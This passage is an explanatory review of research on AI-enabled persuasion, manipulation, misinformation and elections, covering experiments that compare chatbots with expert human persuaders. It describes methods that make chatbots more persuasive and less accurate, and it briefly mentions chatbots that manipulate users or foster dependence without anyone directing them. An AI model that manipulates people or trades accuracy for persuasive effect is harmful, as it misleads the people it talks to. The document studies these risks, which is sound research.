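# Where the real risks of AI-enabled influence lie: misinformation, manipulation, personalisation, scale and concentration of control

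## What AI-enabled influence is and the competing accounts of its dangers

AI-enabled influence is any use of artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, want or do, whether or not anyone intended the change. A political campaign that sends a chatbot to talk to undecided voters is using it, and so is a government that fills a foreign social network with machine-written posts. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help and comes away with a new opinion about nuclear power has also been influenced. Most of the recent concern is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

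There is no longer much doubt that AI systems can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that these systems are now more persuasive than expert human persuaders in text conversations. Researchers disagree about why this should worry anyone, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

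Influence is the broadest of these terms. Persuasion is intentional influence on someone's attitudes or behaviour without force or coercion. This definition excludes a chatbot that threatens to delete a user's files and one that shifts a user's opinion by accident.

Rational persuasion is narrower still: it works only by giving reasons which the person recognises as reasons. The philosophers Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, spell this out. One person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if:

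1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because B recognises some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

The second condition rules out hypnosis, threats and bribes. The third rules out odder cases, in which someone gives reasons and the listener changes her mind, but not because of those reasons. Suppose a caller urges a friend to replace an old phone because it is insecure. The friend doesn't care about security, but notices during the call how bad the line sounds and buys a new phone for that reason. Mitchell and Douglas offer the four conditions as jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all is rational persuasion, though other cases might count too. They also argue that rational persuasion can be wrongful, and that online platforms make its wrongful forms easier.

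The fourth condition, intent, is hard to apply to AI because many philosophers doubt that a chatbot intends anything. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, avoids this problem by treating AI as a technology of persuasion, much like radio or television, so that the persuader is whoever deploys the system. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the requirement of intent. Keeping it has the practical advantage of leaving the word "influence" available for changes that nobody intended.

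Manipulation is influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding, by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion in much the same way. Everyday examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include guilt trips, constant nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on yours. The exact boundary is disputed (nagging, for example, happens openly).

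Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. It is usually called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

A campaign for a new tram line might run a chatbot for residents before their town votes on it. If the chatbot correctly tells a resident that the line would stop outside the hospital, and she supports it for that reason, the campaign has rationally persuaded her. If it tells her that the line will halve her journey to work when it won't, she has received misinformation, and disinformation if the campaign knew the claim was false. If she is lonely and has chatted to it every evening for a month, and it tells her how sad it would be to find that they disagreed about the tram, it is manipulating her, even if everything it says about the tram is true. And if she had only asked an ordinary chatbot to summarise the plans, and the summary happened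 to leave out the main objections, she might have become just as supportive without anyone having persuaded her.

An operator can control what a chatbot argues for in several ways. The simplest is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. Post-training changes the model itself, by training it further to behave in a chosen way. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, so a campaign can use both methods on such a model without asking its original developer.

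### Where the worry came from

Fear of mass persuasion is much older than chatbots. In 1928 the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays published *Propaganda*, which McKenna calls "admirably frank" about manufacturing the conditions in which people come to believe what someone wants them to. Radio, television and the internet each prompted similar discussions of their persuasive power.

The digital version took hold after 2016, with the scandal around Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics company that worked on that year's US presidential election and had links to the campaign over Britain's EU referendum. People feared microtargeting, which means using personal data to tailor a message to each person. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, writes that critics said even then that the company's claims were mostly marketing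 hype, and that later research has largely supported the critics. Simon thinks the myth survived anyway and has resurfaced with AI.

In January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert campaign to shape opinion, often run by a state. Goldstein and his colleagues worried that language models would make such campaigns cheaper and open them to new actors. Burtell and Woodside went further the same year, warning that persuasive AI could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. That October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

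Little evidence supported this at the time, and early systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Three years later, Altman's prediction about persuasion looks right, at least for text conversations and the kinds of expert that researchers have tested so far. Whether the outcomes will be strange, or bad, depends on which of several different dangers one considers.

### Six accounts of the danger

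On the misinformation account, the danger is false content. A chatbot can produce plausible claims faster than anyone can check them, and people will vote, spend money or refuse medical treatment because they believe the false ones. This concern would go away if everything the chatbot told people were true and not misleading.

On the manipulation account, the danger lies in how AI influences people. Even true statements can work on someone through fear, flattery or attachment, and a person moved in that way is not really in control of what she does. Bengio and colleagues report that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself for this reason.

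Personalisation means tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the individual recipient. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks its user what he thought of a debate between two candidates, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of them, in terms chosen for that user alone. The fear is both that such messages are more persuasive and that opponents cannot answer arguments they never see.

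Those who worry about scale think AI-written messages can be dangerous even if none is better than a human's. Software removes most of the time and labour that making and spreading arguments used to take, so one actor can drown out others or make a fringe view look popular. *Can AI persuade us?*, a post on a University of Bath policy blog, describes accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI tools to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum.

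The concentration account is about who controls AI-enabled influence. McKenna worries that a small number of powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society draws on when it debates an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The corporations, campaigns and states best able to obtain and deploy the most capable systems could gain influence. Or, if everyone had equal access, developers could gain it instead, because they decide which positions their models promote.

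Finally, AI may influence people without anyone directing it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not set out to make him believe this. A more ordinary cause is companies optimising products to keep people using them. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which such products fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* treats the problem as closely linked to alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend.

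Some people accept the evidence that AI can persuade people and don't find it alarming. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes it as good news that chatbots change minds by citing evidence and making arguments, because that is how anyone ought to persuade. Simon thinks deeply held political views are too hard to change for AI to decide elections soon, and worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media will reduce trust in them.

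The accounts disagree about what makes AI-enabled influence wrong: its content, method, targeting or quantity, who controls it, or the fact that nobody does. The same campaign can therefore be harmless on one account and serious on another. Suppose an energy company that opposes a carbon tax pays for a chatbot to hold a million conversations in the month before a vote. The chatbot discloses who is paying, gives only true and relevant reasons, and makes the same case to everybody. The campaign involves no misinformation or personalisation, and little or nothing that most people would call manipulation. But if the other side has only volunteers, who manage five thousand conversations between them, the campaign's scale looks like a serious problem. Whether control is also concentrated depends on facts that are not in the transcripts, such as whether the other side could have hired the same model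 on the same terms.

Another example is a fraudster who uses a companion chatbot to feign affection for forty lonely pensioners and talk them out of their savings. This is among the worst kinds of manipulation, but someone who cared only about scale, or about who controls public argument, would hardly notice it.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments with a similar design. In the first of their 2026 studies, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group instead talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the average difference in attitude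 between the people who talked with a persuader and the control group.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference between them afterwards comes from the conversation (or from chance, which has less effect in larger groups). The control group is needed because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice. If that group also chats with a chatbot, researchers can separate persuasion from the effect of simply talking to one. Not every study does this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the control group had no persuasive conversation.

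Here is an invented example. A thousand people rate the statement "the town should build the tram line", and a computer splits them at random into two groups of 500. Both groups start with an average of 50. After the conversations the group that talked to the persuasive chatbot averages 61, and the control group averages 51. The first group moved by 11 points, but one of those points would probably have turned up anyway, so the persuasive effect is

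61 − 51 = 10 percentage points.

Some studies instead report the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread, to make it easier to compare studies that use different scales. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 25 points, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. The standard error is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13 points. Researchers usually narrow this interval by adjusting for people's initial ratings.

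An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people might have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. How many crossed from opposition to support also depends on where they began, so a 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Percentage points can also measure different things. In one table, Bengio and colleagues list a 12-point shift in agreement on policy issues and a 40-point rise in the error rate of people whose work an AI system was trying to sabotage. These two figures can't be compared to judge how persuasive the systems were. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, one percentage point was an extra penny donated from a £1 bonus.

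A rating taken straight after a conversation also can't show whether the change lasts or how many people a message or chatbot would reach. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to contact the same people again weeks or months later. Participants in these studies are mostly paid volunteers who have agreed to talk, whereas a persuader outside a study has to find its audience first. Suppose a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points but talks to only 2,000 people, while a short post moves each reader by a tenth of a point and reaches two million. In total, the chatbot has produced 20,000 points of attitude change and the post 200,000.

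## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and why

In British experiments, a text conversation of about ten minutes with a good chatbot shifts people's agreement with a political statement by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Expert human persuaders shift people less in the same kind of conversation. Most of the change fades over the following months, whether a chatbot or a person caused it.

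### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025). In these, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular stance on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, even though participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

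A conversation with GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model at the time, moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, which moved them 6.1 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their studies were smaller and could more easily have missed a three-point difference.

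Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different post-training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

OpenAI had not published what it changed between those versions, so Hackenburg and colleagues also did some post-training of their own. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. It made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. Reward modelling worked better:

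1. The researchers collected 56,283 earlier conversations, along with how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
3. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

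The reward model filters the chatbot's drafts, so the chatbot itself doesn't need to change. On average, this filtering added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' persuasive effect, which was 7.3 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that a small model from Meta's Llama family rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

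The most advanced commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same filter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the filter has less to choose from. Some simple statistics shows why this would matter. Suppose the real persuasiveness of the drafts has a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with it. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the top-scoring draft of 12 beats choosing one at random by about

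1.63 × r × σ.

With 20 drafts, the multiplier rises only to 1.87. If the drafts are very similar, σ is close to zero, and even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing.

Prompting is far easier than any of this, because it only requires writing instructions. The researchers compared eight prompts. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.6, or 27% more. Some prompts based on research into human persuasion did worse than the bare instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing). Personalisation added less than half a point.

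Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, prompt, post-training and personalisation should have been most persuasive. The actual effect in those conversations averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### AI against expert persuaders

These numbers don't show whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 to find out. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a human or a machine. In the three experiments on attitudes, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies.

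The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They used 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. They also ran a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research beforehand. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each of the expert groups won £1,000.

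| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from comparing them only with the AI in their own experiment. Calculated in the same way, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

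The debaters had almost twice the effect of the ordinary online workers, so skill clearly helped. But when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

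In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. The debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

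The other test in that experiment limited the AI's message length and speed. An elite debater typically took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

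Coached experts can match AI when it is limited to human speed. That makes AI's advantage look much less like superior skill at argument, though a campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

### Claim density

The AI uses its extra speed to make more claims. Claim density is the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. For example, "the tram would stop outside the hospital" counts as a claim, but "the tram would be good for the town" doesn't. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

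Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was correlated with persuasion in both sets of experiments. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion across prompts. In the contest with experts, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. This analysis measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

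Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by just over half as much.

The apparent authority of a computer is a less likely explanation for AI's persuasiveness. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a related study in which people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after chatting with an AI, even when they thought it was a human expert. Participants in the contest with experts also weren't told that they were talking to an AI.

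Claim density probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Nobody has varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, and slowing the AI changed its speed, message length and number of claims at once. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues put words and claims into the same analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they were also persuading people in some other way.

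It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each one might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. These explanations differ greatly in how rational they make the persuasion, and we can't tell from the data which is right. False claims do seem to work about as well as true ones, and in the *Science* study the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate.

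Even so, the results are a problem for a well-known view in political psychology that people mostly reject facts that go against their political identity. If that view were right, stories and appeals to the listener's values should have persuaded people more than evidence did, but in these experiments they generally didn't.

### Voters and candidates

Most people have heard far more about a presidential candidate than about a proposed change to planning law, so persuading them about a candidate should be harder. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this kind of persuasion during three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one candidate or the other. In the US study, the model and the participant exchanged three rounds of messages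 over about six minutes. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

About 2,300 people in the United States took part in an experiment two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic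 drugs.

The effect was smallest for Harris against Trump and largest for psychedelics, probably because few Americans were hearing arguments about Trump for the first time by the autumn of 2024. This is a guess, since the samples differed in other ways too, but it fits the idea that AI persuades by telling people things they haven't heard. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than personality, and far less persuasive when they were not allowed to use facts.

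Waldron puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, likewise estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage, because a conversation takes six minutes of a person's attention and an advert takes less. The shift was also in opinions of a candidate, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

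### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought, because someone can come to agree with a cause without acting on it. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

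Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, people who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave more money to the organisation.

Surprisingly, the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, prompting the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better than the others at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the same prompt came last for signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies came first, at 23.7. The next most effective strategies included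 getting people to plan when and how they would act, and asking for small commitments before larger ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared effects on opinion with effects on signing across the 15 groups in the first experiment and found almost no correlation (0.05). But with only 15 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The comparison between prompts is better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things.

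One likely reason is that the two effects involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about it, but may well need prompting to sign. So claim density explains a good deal about opinions but little about signatures. A campaign could also benefit a lot from using AI to get existing supporters to act, even if it changed no one's mind.

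Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with human experts at getting people to act. For their fourth experiment, they recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, each tried to persuade participants to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked well in the petition study.

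Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Most of that lead came from larger donations, though slightly more people also gave something. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, from stirring their emotions to helping them plan, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these mattered. People who have just been persuaded to donate may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

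### How long the effects last

All the results so far were measured within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their contest with experts. About two-thirds of those in the attitude experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policies again. They did so between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, with most at about 10 months.

| | Straight after (points) | 5 to 10 months later (points) |
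|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining effect was small but probably real, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5.

About four and a half months after that experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, neither the conversation with the AI nor the one with the canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

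Earlier follow-ups found more of the effect remaining because they came sooner. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month. Vargiu and Nai put the figure for Lin and colleagues' US experiment at roughly a third. If opinions kept losing 60% of the remaining change every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Since about 14% was left, most of the loss probably comes early, and a small remainder then lasts. The studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough estimate of how the effect fades.

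These follow-ups show that much of the persuasive effect fades, so its practical importance depends on how soon people act. A campaign that paid for one persuasive conversation with each voter in January would have little effect on a vote in November. If it held the same conversations in the last fortnight before the vote, much more of the effect would probably last until polling day. Fading offers no protection when people act immediately, for example by donating money they later regret giving.

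The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated conversations, since people usually talk to chatbots more than once. Further conversations might add to the effect of the first, keep an opinion from fading, or have less and less effect as the arguments become familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future research.

The follow-up helps address two doubts about the original results. One is that participants only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but that would not easily explain a difference that remained months later. The other is that the AI outperformed humans by sending long messages too fast for people to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human one. That comparison is weak, though, because the human effect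 was so small by then.

### Outside the laboratory

The paid volunteers in the contest with experts typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation about policy, and few people would give a political campaign that much attention without being paid. Outside a study, people can also leave the conversation or hear the opposing case soon afterwards. These differences may matter a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on universal basic income in which a single open conversation in a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them very little.

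The experiments also took place entirely in text, which suits a language model. Canvassers and debaters normally work by speaking and might do better face to face, though other studies have found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. Some of the rules also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste anything into the chat, because the researchers wanted to keep out AI-written text, and they couldn't start typing while waiting for a reply. Speed seems to be the source of the AI's advantage, and a real campaign worker could paste in a prepared paragraph full of facts. The gap between AI and a well-equipped human may therefore be smaller than the one in the experiments.

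Other experts, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might also have done better than the debaters and canvassers. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, but much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. The experiments don't show how an AI would compare with someone the reader already trusts.

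## Misinformation: false content and the loss of trust

A chatbot that persuades people by giving them facts will sometimes give them facts that are wrong. On the misinformation account this is the main danger of AI-enabled influence, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. AI makes false content cheaper, more convincing and more plentiful.
2. More people therefore come across false content.
3. Many of them believe it.
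4. They act on it, for example by voting differently or refusing a vaccine.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI can produce convincing fakes. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests in which chatbots still made fake election images in October 2026. The disagreement is about whether such fakes reach many people, convince them and change what they do.

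### Supply, demand and attention

The best-known sceptical case comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply hardly matters. The internet already held far more free misinformation than anyone could read, and most of it went unnoticed. The average user saw very little. A small group of very active users saw most of it, often because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions and went looking for it. Extra supply would make a difference only if these people had been unable to find enough, and there is no sign of that. (Automated accounts can push a false post in front of more people, but they compete for the same limited attention.)

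More realistic fakes may not make misinformation much more effective. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false images, yet most visual misinformation still uses crude methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. People who already want to believe that officials rigged an election don't need a realistic video to be convinced.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also roughly estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for the added misinformation to outweigh the added reliable news. This is because people see much more reliable news than misinformation. A simple example gives similar numbers. Suppose 5 of every 100 news items a person reads are false. If AI makes reliable news 10% more appealing, the person reads 9.5 more reliable items. For false items to increase by the same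 number, their appeal would have to rise by 190%, or 19 times as much. If only 1 item in 100 is false, their appeal would have to rise by 99 times as much.

This is a demanding test of harm, though. Misinformation could change the result of a close election, or persuade a few thousand parents not to vaccinate their children, even if it is a tiny part of what most people read. Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media, and the effects could be worse elsewhere.

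In a longer paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) add that people judge a claim largely by who makes it. A blurry video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can't easily make a stranger trustworthy. But it can sometimes help get a stranger's work into a trusted outlet. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operation placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world.

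### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay collected counts of misinformation in the 2024 elections from several countries, and AI's share was small in all of them. Many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt those elections.

| Where | What researchers counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
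| United States | Examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined.

The most famous case is a fake recording that spread in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. It made the pro-European candidate seem to be involved in election fraud. The pro-Russian candidate went on to win, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Simon and Altay point out that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread in Slovakia, which would explain both why people shared the recording and why the pro-Russian candidate won.

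All these counts depend on someone noticing that a public post came from AI, so they would miss private conversations with chatbots. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed many voters, there would be other traces, such as a gap between the polls and the results. But if a chatbot persuaded someone a month before the vote, she would give pollsters her new opinion, so the polls and the results would move together. Simon and Altay claim only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, and they accept that subtler ones are possible.

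Campaigns also used AI much less in 2024 than they do now. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. The 2024 elections are therefore weak evidence of what happens when campaigns spend heavily on AI adverts. Part of the argument about demand also doesn't apply to advertising, because a campaign can pay to reach people who never went looking for its message.

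Not all of these adverts contained falsehoods, but Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many did not disclose that AI had made them.

Even so, the adverts didn't sway voters, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

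An election result is weak evidence of what adverts do, because Talarico might have won by more without them. Earlier experiments on ordinary political advertising are better evidence. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, showing 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months had minimal effect.

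AI adverts would have to be much more persuasive than ordinary ones to change this, and they probably aren't. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a study at Utah Valley University in which deepfakes changed opinions about as much as real videos did. That is alarming if the deepfake shows something that never happened. But it also means a campaign would be little more persuasive if it replaced real footage with fake, unless it has no real footage that makes the point.

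Believing something false also doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. Simon and Altay cite several studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's beliefs but had a negligible effect on how they felt about candidates or planned to vote. Misinformation may therefore change few votes even when people believe it.

This reasoning doesn't apply to false information about how to vote. Someone who believes the wrong registration deadline can lose her vote without changing any of her opinions. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that about 92% to 95% of chatbots' answers about the time, place and rules of voting were accurate. The answers were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

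About 8% of American adults, or 80,000 in every million, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of those 80,000 people had asked one question about voting procedures, between 4,000 and 6,400 would have received a wrong answer, either through an ordinary mistake or because someone had planted false content for chatbots to repeat. Many of the errors would have been harmless, and some people would have checked, but a local election can be decided by fewer than 4,000 votes.

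### Accuracy in persuasive conversations

The sceptics' argument is weakest for conversations with chatbots. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the mistakes chatbots make with ordinary users, because they saw no clear way those mistakes could pose a significant risk to society. They also called it entirely speculative that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Their point about demand is that most people don't look for falsehoods, but people who ask a chatbot about housing policy may get falsehoods without looking for them.

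In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by their persuasive chatbots. An AI model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and its scores were close to those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

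| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model to open-weight models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning those models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using the newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
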